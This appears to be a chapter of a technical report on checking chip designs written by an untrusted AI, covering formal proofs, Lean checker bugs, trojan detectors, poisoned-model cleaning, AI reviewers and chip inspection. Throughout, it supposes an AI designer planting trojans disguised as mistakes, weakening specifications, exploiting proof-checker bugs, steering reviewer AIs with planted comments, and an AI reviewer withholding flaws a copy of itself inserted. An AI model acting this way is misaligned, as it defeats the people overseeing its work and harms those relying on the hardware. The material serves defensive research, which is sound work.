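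Engineers often write properties as assertions, which are rules that software can either prove or only check during a simulation. Imtiaz, Reinsalu and Ghasempouri (2025), in *Translating Common Security Assertions Across Processor Designs*, adapted 33 assertions from one processor to another. One of them allows a write to a status register only if the write carries that register's address. The researchers tested the assertions in simulation on trojans that ChatGPT had written based on them, including one with about a 2 in 10^22 chance of triggering at random. They could test this way only because ChatGPT also supplied test cases that triggered the trojans. A company facing an unknown trojan has no such test cases, so it needs a proof.

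### Information-flow proofs

An information-flow proof shows that a secret, such as the signing key, can't influence any output it shouldn't. The software makes two copies of the design and gives them different keys but otherwise identical inputs. If any input makes a public output differ between the copies, the key influenced that output.

A debug output might normally repeat an input bit but show a bit of the key when the 64-bit trigger arrives. The two copies agree on almost every input. The solver looks for a disagreement, which requires the trigger wire to be on, so it finds the hidden number as before. The person who wrote the rule only had to state that the key must not reach the debug output and didn't have to imagine how it might.

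Signatures are harder, because they have to depend on the key. The rule must exempt them, and a designer can use the exemption. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the chip chooses a fresh secret number k for each message and calculates

s = (h + r·x) / k (mod n),

where x is the secret key, h is a digest of the message, n is a public constant, and r and s form the signature. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the key as x = (s·k − h) / r (mod n). If the AI's circuit picks k in a way that an outsider can predict, every signature is valid and every signature gives away the key. An information-flow proof would not object. One remedy is to require a standard method that calculates k from the key and the message. Each message then has exactly one correct signature, and the company can use equivalence checking against a trusted reference.

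The table shows how the methods treat the 64-bit trigger in three places.

| Check | Trigger resets the counter, in the netlist only | Trigger resets the counter, in the RTL | Trigger sends the key to a debug output, in the RTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence of RTL and netlist | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Property of the RTL: the count never falls | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
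| Information flow in the RTL: the key affects only signatures | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

### Why the author of a proof does not matter

If the software reports a bad input, anyone can confirm it by running the design on that input. If it reports that none exists, it should supply a proof, which is a list of steps that each follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A separate and much simpler program, called a checker, then goes through the list and rejects any invalid step. The checker applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof, so a proof that passes is equally reliable whether it came from an untrusted AI or a trusted mathematician.

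Finding a proof can mean searching through an enormous number of candidates, but checking one takes a single pass. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a proof language with a checker of only 300 lines of code, which is short enough for people to read in full.

The company must require a proof, because a search for flaws can miss a trojan. A security block already contains a circuit that computes digests, and a trojan could use it to wait for an input whose digest has a certain value. To find such an input, a solver would have to run the digest function backwards, which is practically impossible if the function is good. The search would go on until somebody stopped it, and the design might look clean. But the AI could not prove that the count never falls, because the trojan can make it fall.

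All this assumes that the checker is correct. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a small core program, the kernel, does the final check. A proof in Lean is only as reliable as its kernel, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes. In 2026, people and AI systems found several ways to make the kernel accept false proofs:

- On July 22, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, called comparator, was not affected.
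- Six days later, Lean fixed another bug, which worked even against comparator. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not share it. But according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed both programs by exploiting an unrelated bug in each.
- In September, Lean closed three more routes to a false proof, all of which an OpenAI researcher had found using the company's internal models. Nanoda accepted the false proof from one of them as well.

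The September bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they hardly matter to an honest author. But an AI that may want a false proof to pass would look for weaknesses in the checker as well as for proofs, so the bugs matter a great deal when such an AI is the author.

Using several independent checkers makes this harder. Lean lists four kernels, and a false proof that passes one may fail another. The company can also keep its proofs and recheck them whenever a kernel bug is fixed, which would expose any that relied on the bug. For many circuit properties, it can use the simpler logic of SAT solvers, whose proofs need a smaller checker than Lean's.

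Other loopholes lie outside the kernel. A proof file can introduce the desired conclusion as an axiom, an assumption accepted without proof, and then cite it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends checking which axioms each proof uses. It also warns against a Lean command that accepts the results of compiled code, because people must then also trust the whole compiler.

### The case for provably compliant hardware

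Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, want to use proofs to control AI systems that may be hostile and more capable than any human hacker. Their argument therefore applies directly to an untrusted AI designer, unlike most research on hardware security. AI would write the designs and proofs, people would decide on the specifications with AI's help, and no AI would write the proof checker. Chips built this way would be "provably compliant hardware". Their examples include chips that work only in permitted places and chips that stop without a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. These closely resemble the location checks and licences in the previous section.

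Their central argument is that testing can reveal flaws but can't show that there are none. A computer has a finite number of states, so a safety property either has a proof or has an exception. A sufficiently capable attacker may find the exception. A proof removes that possibility, because even the cleverest attacker can't do what is logically impossible.

In principle, any correct digital circuit can be proved correct, but the proof may be too long to write down. A proof that went through every 64-bit input separately would have 1.8 × 10^19 cases. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answers that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems so that proofs are manageable. An untrusted AI's design would be accepted only with a proof, so if the AI can't prove a clever circuit correct, it has to submit a simpler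 one that it can.

Andrew Dickson argues in his post that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers proved that its software was free of certain internal errors, but an analysis of earlier Mars missions attributes only about 20 percent of the risk of failure to software, and the proof did not address the rest. Dickson also doubts that anyone can model a human body or a society well enough to prove that an AI will do no harm, and he doubts that AI will soon make such modelling possible.

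These doubts apply less to a usage counter, because the requirement that its count never fall can be stated without modelling a human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, broadly favours using AI to develop formally verified software and tools, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he objects to treating this as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that a specification can also include probabilities, so a proof could establish a low failure rate instead of zero failures.

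But one of Dickson's objections applies fully to chips. Even a correct proof doesn't show that a given machine is the one it describes. The machine's wires may differ from the design, or someone may have added a backdoor. He concludes that proofs about physical systems need continuous physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro accept part of this, since they call for provably protected manufacturing and for chips that people can inspect more easily.

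A commenter in the discussion also asks how anyone could specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some server elsewhere on the internet. People can prove what a program does, but to prove that it harms nothing else, they would first have to describe everything else. The same difficulty would affect the more ambitious mechanisms, such as a flexHEG that must recognise forbidden AI training. Specifying what a disguised training run looks like is much harder than specifying that the guarantee processor blocks all traffic when a count passes a limit.

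### Specifications that are wrong or incomplete

A proof shows that a design satisfies a formal statement, but that statement may not capture what people meant. This specification gap causes problems in practice even when nobody is trying to exploit it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a project using a large group of AI agents in which the proof checker Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. The survey also reports an audit that found hundreds of defects in sets of Lean test problems, including statements that were true only because their conditions could never be met.

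An untrusted AI could do the same with a security property. Suppose the property is "when the chip is in secure mode and test mode, the key store is locked", and the design never enables both modes at once. The property then holds even if the key store is always open. Software can catch this by checking that the condition can occur, but an AI could pass that check by choosing a condition that occurs only rarely.

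The assumptions behind a proof are just as dangerous. Engineers often prove a property by assuming that the surrounding circuits behave in a certain way, for example that the debug input stays inactive after the chip leaves the factory. If the chip's owner can activate that input, the proof is still valid but does not apply to that chip.

An AI reviewing a specification can miss errors. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that in a large Lean project on the theory of machine learning, three false or wrongly stated claims survived several rounds of review by the AI itself. The agent kept trying to repair its proofs until a human found counterexamples to the statements. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. These errors were unintentional, and the failed proofs gave some warning. A dishonest designer would prefer a statement that is too weak, because its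 proof would succeed and give no such warning.

Specifications also leave some behaviour undefined. Many circuits send data on a set of wires together with a "valid" signal, and the specification defines the data only for cycles in which that signal is on. In other cycles the wires may carry anything, so a designer could use those cycles to send out the key one bit at a time. Every property about valid data would still hold, and an equivalence check that ignores unspecified outputs would pass.

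An information-flow proof would catch this if it covers the wires in every cycle. The company could also demand a complete specification that gives every output a required value at all times, such as zero when the data are not valid. This leaves less freedom to optimise the circuit, but for a few thousand gates the loss should be acceptable.

A recent software example involved both an omission and a fault outside the proof. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (shared on a forum by bumbledraven, 2026) describes two bugs that a researcher found in a proved program. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which the specification did not forbid. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which the program ran.

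### Physical effects outside the model

RTL describes a chip's ones and zeros but not its voltages, heat or radiation. When a stored bit changes from 0 to 1, current flows. A designer could connect the key to a few registers that switch back and forth when a key bit is 1 and stay still when it is 0. If the registers' values never reach an output, the circuit calculates everything correctly and passes the information-flow proof, but someone measuring the chip's power use could still read the key.

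Engineers can extend the model to cover some of these leaks. One method, masking, splits each key bit x into two bits, a and b, so that x is 1 exactly when a and b differ. The chip chooses a at random and sets b accordingly. Each bit alone is 1 half the time, whatever the value of x. Software can then prove that no single wire depends on x. The proof assumes that a is truly random and that the attacker can observe only one wire at a time. But on a real chip, neighbouring wires influence each other, and one measurement may combine signals from several wires.

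Some trojans don't exist in the RTL. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that adds a tiny capacitor to the chip. Each time a rare instruction runs, the capacitor gains a little charge, and when it is full, it opens a backdoor. That instruction does nothing unusual in the RTL, so a proof about the RTL cannot exclude the attack. Either an AI that produces the layout or a dishonest factory could add the capacitor, so people would have to examine both the layout and the finished chip.

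### Corrupted design tools

Even if the RTL is sound, the synthesis software could add a trojan to the netlist. An equivalence check would find the addition, but a compromised compiler could have altered the checker. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed that such a compiler can also insert its malicious code into new compilers built from clean source code.

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into binary code, which the computer runs. Thompson's attack has three steps.

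1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, keeps the binary and restores the original source.

The source of the compiler and of the login program is now clean. But each time someone uses the corrupted binary to compile the compiler, it puts both changes into the new binary, so reading the source can't reveal the attack. A synthesis tool could carry a similar trojan that acts only when it recognises a signing circuit, and a proof checker could carry one that makes it accept a certain false proof.

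David A. Wheeler proposed a defence in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). It checks a suspect compiler, A, using a second compiler, T, of unrelated origin. First, T compiles A's source code. The result, X, should do what that source code says, although its binary differs from A because T translates differently. X then compiles the same source code to produce Y. If A was faithfully compiled from its own source code, A and X do the same thing, so they should produce identical results when each compiles that code. If A was corrupted, it would differ from Y.

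The method requires that A was compiled with itself and that compiling the same source always gives the same result. T doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it has no trojan that affects this test. If an AI wrote both compilers, they might share a trojan. A safer choice for T would be a compiler from before AI systems could write such code. This suggestion is an inference from Wheeler's method, which he designed with human attackers in mind.

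A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source, so people still have to read the source for trojans. Wheeler's method also does not work directly on circuits, because two trustworthy synthesis tools usually produce different netlists from the same RTL. Circuits need an equivalence check instead, and Wheeler's method can help establish that the checking program is sound. The computer running the checker may also have flaws, but running the same small checker on several unrelated computers reduces that risk.

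### What AI provers have changed

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving designs correct was the labour required. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that people had produced fully proved operating systems only with enormous effort. In November 2025, *Large Lemma Miners* reviewed earlier uses of language models in hardware design and still found none that proved hardware correct against a given formal specification.

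By the following July, AI could do this routinely for small circuits. In *CircuitProver*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled 63 tasks, including adders, memories and control circuits. A fixed program translates each design into Lean, and an AI agent then writes a formal specification and a proof. The system solved 31 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, 47 with Sonnet 4.6, and all 63 with Opus 4.8, which averaged about eight minutes per task. A divider from Rocket, an open processor, took about 41 minutes.

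Many of these proofs hold for every circuit width at once. One example is a proof about an adder that works on blocks of b bits and takes a shortcut when the two numbers differ in every bit of a block. The two blocks then always add up to 2^b − 1. With 4-bit blocks the sum is 15, so an incoming carry of 1 makes 16 and produces an outgoing carry, while an incoming carry of 0 does not. The circuit can therefore pass the incoming carry straight on. Once the agent has proved this for a block of arbitrary size, it can extend the result to the whole adder.

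The weak point is the specification. The agent writes it from a description in ordinary language, and Yang and colleagues check it by trying all inputs at small widths. If an untrusted AI wrote both the design and the specification, it could in principle give both the same flaw that appears only at 64 bits. The tests at small widths would miss the flaw, and the proof would still succeed. People could read the specification instead of the design, but this may save them little work, because the designs average about 43 lines and the specifications about 39. For one divider, the specification is longer than the design.

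Larger designs benefit more. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*, Lee and Kang (2026) verified a processor with any number of cores, each of which reorders instructions to save time. They proved that, for every program, the processor gives only results allowed by RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Agents based on Claude and Codex wrote most of the proofs in Rocq, a system similar to Lean. The agents could freely change invariants and intermediate steps, because these do not affect what the final theorem states, but they needed the researchers' approval to change the agreed specifications or the hardware design.

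This division of labour would suit an untrusted AI well. The researchers manually reviewed about 500 lines of definitions an agent had generated when it extended the RISC-V rules. One agent found a mistake in a specification the researchers had written for an intermediate step. Another time, an agent wrote a rule for certain memory operations that was stricter than the hardware, and the researchers had to suggest a better one. Somebody notices a rule that is too strict because it makes the proof fail, but a rule that is too loose could let a flawed design through.

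The theorem does not cover the processor's caches, the fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Lee and Kang also rely on a program that translates the design into one version for the proof and another for synthesis. This program is part of the proof's trusted computing base, because an error in it could make the two versions differ. *Rtl2lean* (2026) works on the related problem of translating existing RTL into Lean. *CktFormalizer* (2026) instead has agents write the circuit in a language embedded in Lean, then tests the resulting hardware code.

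In most current systems, the AI makes suggestions that other software accepts or rejects. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes tools in which a language model proposes an invariant and a solver tests it. If the solver finds a step that breaks the invariant, the model tries again. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false result. Other tools let the model rewrite parts of the proof engine to make it faster. With an untrusted AI, this would be safe only if the engine still produced proofs that an independent checker could confirm.

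AI provers were improving quickly before these projects. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 percent of Metamath theorems in 2020 and a Meta system proved 82.6 percent in 2022. Once people have settled the statement to be proved and its definitions, proving it for a few thousand gates should now rarely be the slow part of a project.

If proofs are easy to produce, the company can require a new one after every revision, prove hundreds of properties instead of a few, and reject any design that arrives without a proof. The proofs still don't show which properties the company forgot to specify, how much information the chip leaks through its power use, or what the factory made.

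An untrusted AI can help find the forgotten properties. Adding a requirement never weakens a specification, so the company can let several AIs propose any number of them and have the designer prove that the design meets each one. Useless proposals waste some computing time, but others may close a gap in the specification. But each assumption or exemption reduces what the proof covers, so people need to approve every one themselves, starting with the exemption that allows signatures to depend on the key.

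## Experiments on finding planted flaws in design files

A proof can rule out only behavior that someone has thought to forbid. To catch other flaws, the company depends on people and programs that examine the security block without knowing which flaws to look for. To measure how well such reviewers do, researchers plant flaws in RTL or netlists and count how many a reviewer finds. The detection rate is the share of flawed designs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound designs that the reviewer flags.

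### Early structural detectors

The first detectors looked for features typical of triggers. FANCI, a program from 2013, calculated how often each input of a small circuit affects its output. In a circuit that compares 64 bits with a hidden number, changing one bit affects the output only if the other 63 already match, which happens about once in 9 × 10^18 cases. Normal circuits contain few inputs that so rarely affect the output, so FANCI marked such wires for inspection. VeriTrust, from the same year, looked for logic that did not affect any result in the design's functional tests. Other researchers later designed trojans that evaded both programs.

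### What experts and formal tools missed

In *HardFails*, Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2019) tested human experts and formal tools on the same set of bugs. With engineers at Intel, they planted 21 security bugs in PULPissimo, an open RISC-V chip design. They modelled most of the bugs on known vulnerabilities in real products. Fifty-four teams, seven of them from industry, entered the Hack@DAC contest, whose eight-hour final round used this design.

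The teams found about half of the planted bugs (10 or 11, since the paper's table and text differ on one). They also found ten bugs that nobody had planted. The researchers then tried a leading commercial set of formal tools on all 31 bugs, which caught 15. Both the teams and the tools missed five bugs. The table gives some examples.

| Bug | Expert teams | Formal tools |
|---|---|---|
| The debug unit checks only 31 of a password's 32 bits | Missed | Found |
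| A reset clears the register that locks some of the chip's pins | Missed | Found |
| The debug password is fixed in the code | Found | Missed |
| Ordinary software can write to a privileged register | Found | Missed |
| The encryption key sits in unprotected memory | Missed | Missed |
| The cryptographic module uses an insecure digest function | Missed | Missed |

The teams mostly read code and ran simulations, and some started with the parts where they expected trouble, such as the debug interface. They did less well on bugs that involved several modules, finding 9 of 16. They also overlooked an overflow in the debug unit's password checker because it contained so many other bugs.

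The researchers already knew each bug and could aim a property at it, which gave the formal tools an advantage, but they could write properties for only 17 of the 31. When they loaded the whole chip, the tool ran out of memory and crashed, so they had to choose which modules to include. Nobody can tell from the RTL alone whether the misplaced encryption key is safe, because firmware decides at start-up which memory is protected. The tools caught 60 percent of the bugs that gave an attacker extra privileges but only 17 percent of those that leaked secrets, which is a poor result for checking a block that stores keys.

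AI provers have since come to do much of the work of writing properties and proofs. They would help with the bugs that the researchers could describe but had trouble proving. They would help less with the insecure digest function, because a module that correctly computes a weak function passes every check unless the specification requires a strong one.

### More recent contests

Hack@DAC's organisers have since moved to OpenTitan, an open security chip that does much the same job as the company's security block. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe searching altered versions of the chip for bugs at Hack@DAC in 2024 and 2025 and at a sister contest, Hack@CHES, in 2025. They report which method exposed which bug, but not how many bugs they missed or false alarms they raised.

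Ordinary regression tests showed that debug functions stayed on after the chip entered its production state. They also exposed an error signal that a hidden counter held back until the count passed a threshold, a design close to a trojan with a timer. An information-flow check found a path from the encryption key to a register that software can read. Lint, a program that looks for suspicious coding patterns, pointed to a skipped integrity check on the start-up code. Fuzzing, which keeps changing the inputs to reach untested states, led the team to a random-number source whose health alarms had fixed values and so could never go off.

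GPT-4o helped find a bug in which a single setting switched off the masking that keeps the encryption key from leaking through power use. The encrypted messages stay correct, so neither ordinary tests nor an equivalence check would reveal the change.

Paria and colleagues treated everything their tools flagged as a suspicion until a simulation or a formal trace confirmed it. Some bugs turned up under several methods; formal verification, lint and the language model all led to the same fault in the logic that erases secrets. The team reports others under only one method, so a company that relies on a single method should expect to miss some bugs.

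### Detecting trojans written by AI

A contest supplies a few dozen bugs, far too few to train a detector. For *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-4.1 add trojans to about 4,000 small public designs, producing more than 17,000 trojaned versions. Some trojans change results, while others leak information, block the circuit or slow it down.

The detector uses a language model trained on RTL to turn each module into a list of numbers that represents its content. A separate program, trained on labelled examples, then uses those numbers to predict whether the module contains a trojan. On 4,407 test modules, the detector found about 99 percent of the trojans. GPT-4o, when just asked whether a module had a trojan, found 94 percent. An older method that converts the code into a graph found 20 percent.

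The detector can also rank a module's lines by how suspicious they look. The trojan's lines consistently ranked in the top 3 to 5 percent, so a person could start by reading only a few lines of a typical module. The detector was worse at identifying the kind of trojan, with an accuracy of 80 to 84 percent.

Xiao and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, but a rough one can be calculated from their rounded figures. About 880 of the test modules were clean and 3,530 had trojans. If the detector found 99 percent of the trojans, and 98 to 99 percent of its alarms were right, it raised between 35 and 71 false alarms, or roughly 4 to 8 percent of the clean modules.

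These results probably overstate how well the detector works. GPT-4.1 wrote the trojans in both the training and test sets, so the detector may have learned patterns specific to that model. The modules average about 110 lines and stand alone, whereas many of the bugs that experts missed in PULPissimo involved several modules. Each original design also had up to four trojaned versions. If these were split between the training and test sets, the detector was tested on code that was mostly the same as code in its training set. How well it would detect trojans written by a different AI is unknown, especially if that AI could test them against a copy of the detector.

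Simulation is no substitute for such a detector: in *CITADEL* (2026), AI-written trojans passed large-scale random simulation.

### Cleaning a poisoned model

If the danger comes from poisoned training, the company could try to clean the AI before it designs anything. Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026) tested this in *RTLGuard* on four open models that write RTL. They first poisoned the models by training them on trojaned examples, after which between 68 and 94 percent of the models' answers to 100 test prompts contained trojans.

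To clean a poisoned model, the researchers first trained another, usually smaller, model on 5,000 trusted examples. They then trained the poisoned model to give answers and represent code internally in ways similar to the trusted one. This method does not require knowing what triggers the poisoned behaviour. With the best trusted model in each case, the share of trojaned answers fell to 16 to 18 percent. A variant of the training method lowered it to 9 percent for one model, but the test used only 100 prompts, so the true figure could be about 4 to 16 percent.

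Another language model judged which answers contained trojans. The researchers checked all the answers that the model still labelled as trojaned in their main setting, and a sample of those it had cleared, and agreed with more than 90 percent of its verdicts.

The effect of cleaning on skill varied between models. One model solved 32 percent of a standard set of design tasks before the poisoning, 19 percent after it and 46 percent after the cleaning. But CodeV-R1, the strongest of the four, fell from 57 percent to 29 after the poisoning and recovered only to 31 after the cleaning. One possible reason is that cleaning makes a model more like the trusted one, which may be weaker. If so, the method would be least attractive for the most capable AIs, because a company with an equally capable trusted model could use that instead.

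Even at 9 percent, about one design in eleven would contain a trojan, so the company would have to check each design as if nobody had cleaned the model. Cleaning also addresses only poisoning. Rezakhani and colleagues did not test it on a model that plants flaws for reasons of its own.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers now find real flaws in designs much like the company's security block. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to review three open projects that build roots of trust, the parts that check a system's firmware at start-up and sign its attestations. One agent summarises the project's security rules. Others read the files one by one and report suspected bugs, and a separate agent tries to refute each report. For each report that survives, another agent writes a test that must trigger the bug without changing the code under review.

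The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security bugs, although some may be the same bug reported in different runs. Most were in firmware, but five were in OpenTitan's RTL, where the agents reviewed 23,500 lines for $146 and all five of their reports were correct. These bugs had gone unnoticed through years of public development.

To estimate how much the agents miss, MacDonald and colleagues had them search an older version of the firmware for Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips. That version contained 34 security bugs that the maintainers had fixed after the models' training data ended. The agents reported 10 of these bugs when running on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 when running on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Both final reports omitted the same seven bugs that weaken extra protections, such as erasing secrets after use or guarding against side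 channels. A saboteur might well choose such flaws, because the chip works normally with them.

Of the 25 distinct issues found over five runs on the same code, 16 appeared in only one run, so a company should repeat the search. When more than one maintainer judged a report, they agreed only about half the time on whether it described a security bug. One maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself, and less to whether a required protection was missing.

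The agents do better when they judge only one small module. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 114 pairs of modules, each pair made up of a correct and a buggy version of the same design. Twelve models saw one version at a time, together with its specification, and had to decide whether it was correct. Eleven missed at most 3.5 percent of the bugs. False alarms were the larger problem, with rates from 2 to 59 percent. Many came from models that misapplied a rule of the Verilog language or invented a requirement that was not in the specification.

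The best reviewer, Claude Haiku 5.5, missed three or four of the 114 bugs, depending on its settings, and wrongly rejected two correct modules. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict made three of the weaker models 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate. Asking the same model five times and taking a vote did not help, because it nearly always gave the same answer. A vote among models from three providers only matched the best single model.

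Mahmud's bugs all made the module fail an ordinary test, which a dormant trojan would not do. The reviewers also knew which module to examine, whereas in a large project they would first have to find the right place. *HWE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on repairing 417 real hardware bugs, reports that locating the fault is one of the stages at which agents fail.

A more serious obstacle to using these results for an untrusted designer is that MacDonald and colleagues assume the code was not written to manipulate the reviewer. They warn that this may be false for outside contributors. An untrusted AI could claim in a comment that another module performs a missing check, or address instructions to the reviewing AI. The company can strip out comments and rename signals before the review, but it can't remove a misleading structure as easily, because the structure is part of the design.

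### The pile of false alarms

Suppose a chip has 10,000 modules and one of them contains a planted flaw. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent flags about 100 modules without flaws. Even if it also flags the flawed one, only about one alarm in 101 is correct.

Xiao and colleagues' detector would do worse, raising 400 to 800 false alarms on the same chip at its false-alarm rate of 4 to 8 percent. Nearly all of its alarms were correct in the experiment because four out of five test modules had trojans. If only one module in 10,000 were flawed, at most one alarm in 400 would be correct. GPT-4.1, which had the highest false-alarm rate in Mahmud's test, would reject about 5,900 sound modules.

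A hundred alarms are still manageable. If an engineer needs half a day for each, checking them all takes 50 working days, which is acceptable for an important chip. But after 60 false alarms, the engineer may dismiss the real one too quickly, particularly if the designer has supplied a plausible explanation for it.

A second, independent detector would cut the number of false alarms to about one if the company investigated only modules that both detectors flag. But if each detector finds 90 percent of flaws, both would flag only 81 percent. The sceptical agent in MJOLNIR similarly discarded real bugs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents that read the files found 18 of the 34 known bugs, but the sceptical reviews then threw out eight of those 18.

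Since an AI can easily rewrite a module, the company could replace every flagged module instead of working out whether the alarm was real. But each rewrite gives a dishonest designer another chance to slip a flaw past the detector. If the detector catches 99 percent of flawed versions, an AI that puts a different flaw in each of 69 rewrites has an even chance of getting at least one past it. The company should limit the number of rewrites or give flagged modules to a different designer.

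Checking less of the chip is the most effective way to reduce false alarms. If the security block has 50 modules, a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces an average of one false alarm every two reviews. The company can then investigate every alarm thoroughly and use a more sensitive detector, which would raise too many false alarms if used on the whole chip.

### Flaws that look like mistakes

Most benchmark trojans are small additions to a finished design, with a recognisable trigger and effect. Contest bugs are more varied, but they have a similar weakness as tests because the original design is public. *AttackonCTF*, a study cited by MacDonald and colleagues, showed that language models can find contest bugs by comparing versions of the code instead of reasoning about security. The company has no clean original to compare with, because the AI wrote the whole block.

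Mahmud measured how much tests with artificial flaws can overstate reviewers' ability to find real ones. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug, made by a language model that was trying to write correct code, and an artificial one, made by changing a single operator. The twelve reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the artificial one in 9 of 504. A changed operator stands out, whereas a real bug is surrounded by code that the model generated to look right. The models were not trying to hide their bugs, and a capable AI that did try would presumably hide them better.

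Such an AI could avoid triggers and choose a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. Examples are the 31-bit password check, the masking setting, and the 64-bit usage counter that starts again from zero. Each takes only a line or two and has no unusual structure for a detector to notice.

The experiments are still useful for deciding where to look. Reviewers tend to miss bugs that involve several modules, depend on firmware or weaken a protection without changing any result. This should also be true of chips designed by an AI, because it depends on the design rather than the designer. The detection rates apply much less well to an untrusted AI, because it might adapt its flaws to a particular reviewer, which the people and models that planted these flaws did not do.

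### What a perfect score on planted flaws would prove

The company can test its own reviewers by planting flaws in copies of the security block. Suppose it plants 40 and the reviewers find all of them. If they miss a share p of such flaws on average, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − p)^40.

For p = 7.2 percent, this chance is 5 percent, so the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 7 percent. If the reviewers had missed one flaw, the limit would have been about 11 percent. To show a miss rate below 1 percent, they would have to find all of 299 planted flaws, and to show a rate below 0.1 percent, all of about 3,000.

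The obvious way to produce that many flaws is to have an AI write them, but MacDonald and colleagues report that models often refused to write new vulnerabilities in their preliminary experiments. The planted flaws also have to resemble the ones the company fears, because the 7 percent limit applies only to flaws like those planted. If the company plants simple operator changes, the result is little evidence of whether reviewers would catch a weakened random-number generator. In Mahmud's comparison, reviewers missed real bugs about three times as often as artificial ones, and those real bugs were honest mistakes rather than deliberate flaws.

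When the reviewer is an AI, the test measures its ability to find flaws but not its willingness to report them. It could report all 40 planted flaws and omit one that a copy of itself put in the real design. The company could ask the designer AI to write some of the test flaws so that they share its style, but the AI might deliberately make them easy to find. It is safer to have people and unrelated AIs write flaws too, and to mix the altered copies with the real design so that the reviewer can't tell which one the factory will make.

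## Laboratory inspection and trusted fabrication

Suppose the company's AI wrote a debug unit that checks only 31 of a password's 32 bits, and no reviewer noticed. The approved layout would contain the flaw, and so would every chip made from it. Inspectors look for differences between the chip and the layout, so they would find nothing wrong however many chips they opened. Inspection protects against people who tamper with the design or the chips after the company has approved the design, such as someone who alters the file on its way to the factory, a dishonest factory employee, or a supplier who swaps the chips.

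Nearly all the research on inspection assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory. Its results should presumably also hold for an AI-designed chip once the company has good reason to trust the layout. The results apply less well to defences that keep part of the design secret from the attacker, because the AI that drew the layout had access to the whole design.

### Reading a chip under the microscope

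Engineers build digital circuits from standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as an inverter or a two-input gate. A factory offers a library of several hundred types. The cells sit in rows at the bottom of the chip, beneath a stack of metal wiring, and filler cells without logic occupy the gaps. A laboratory can inspect a chip destructively by etching or polishing away the wiring one layer at a time and photographing each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which can show individual transistors.

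In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues took a shorter route, from the back of the chip.

1. The laboratory mills and etches away the silicon from behind until the underside of the cells is exposed.
2. The microscope photographs the surface in small tiles, and software stitches them together.
3. Software lines up the picture with the layout file, corrects for distortion and cuts out every cell.
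4. Where the layout shows a filler cell, the software looks for vias, the metal plugs that connect logic to the wiring. If it finds any, someone may have added a logic cell there.
5. Everywhere else, it compares each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the layout.

The researchers split into two teams and used four real chips, each made on a different process. The red team planted ten differences per chip, four added cells and six replaced cells, at random positions. It altered the layout files instead of the silicon, which produces the same mismatch between the two. The blue team then had to find the differences.

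| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced 360 of the 517 false alarms across the four chips. Even on that chip, the software flagged only about one sound cell in 4,100, whereas detectors flag 1 percent or more of sound modules in RTL. An analyst who needed two minutes for each of the 360 alarms could check them all in twelve hours. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms.

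The company can also use the red team's method to test a laboratory cheaply. It can alter a few cells in a copy of the layout file, send the copy with an ordinary chip, and see whether the laboratory reports the differences. The same test works for comparison software written by an AI. But with this method the laboratory photographs only the lowest part of the chip, so it would miss a change confined to the upper wiring.

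### Cells that look alike

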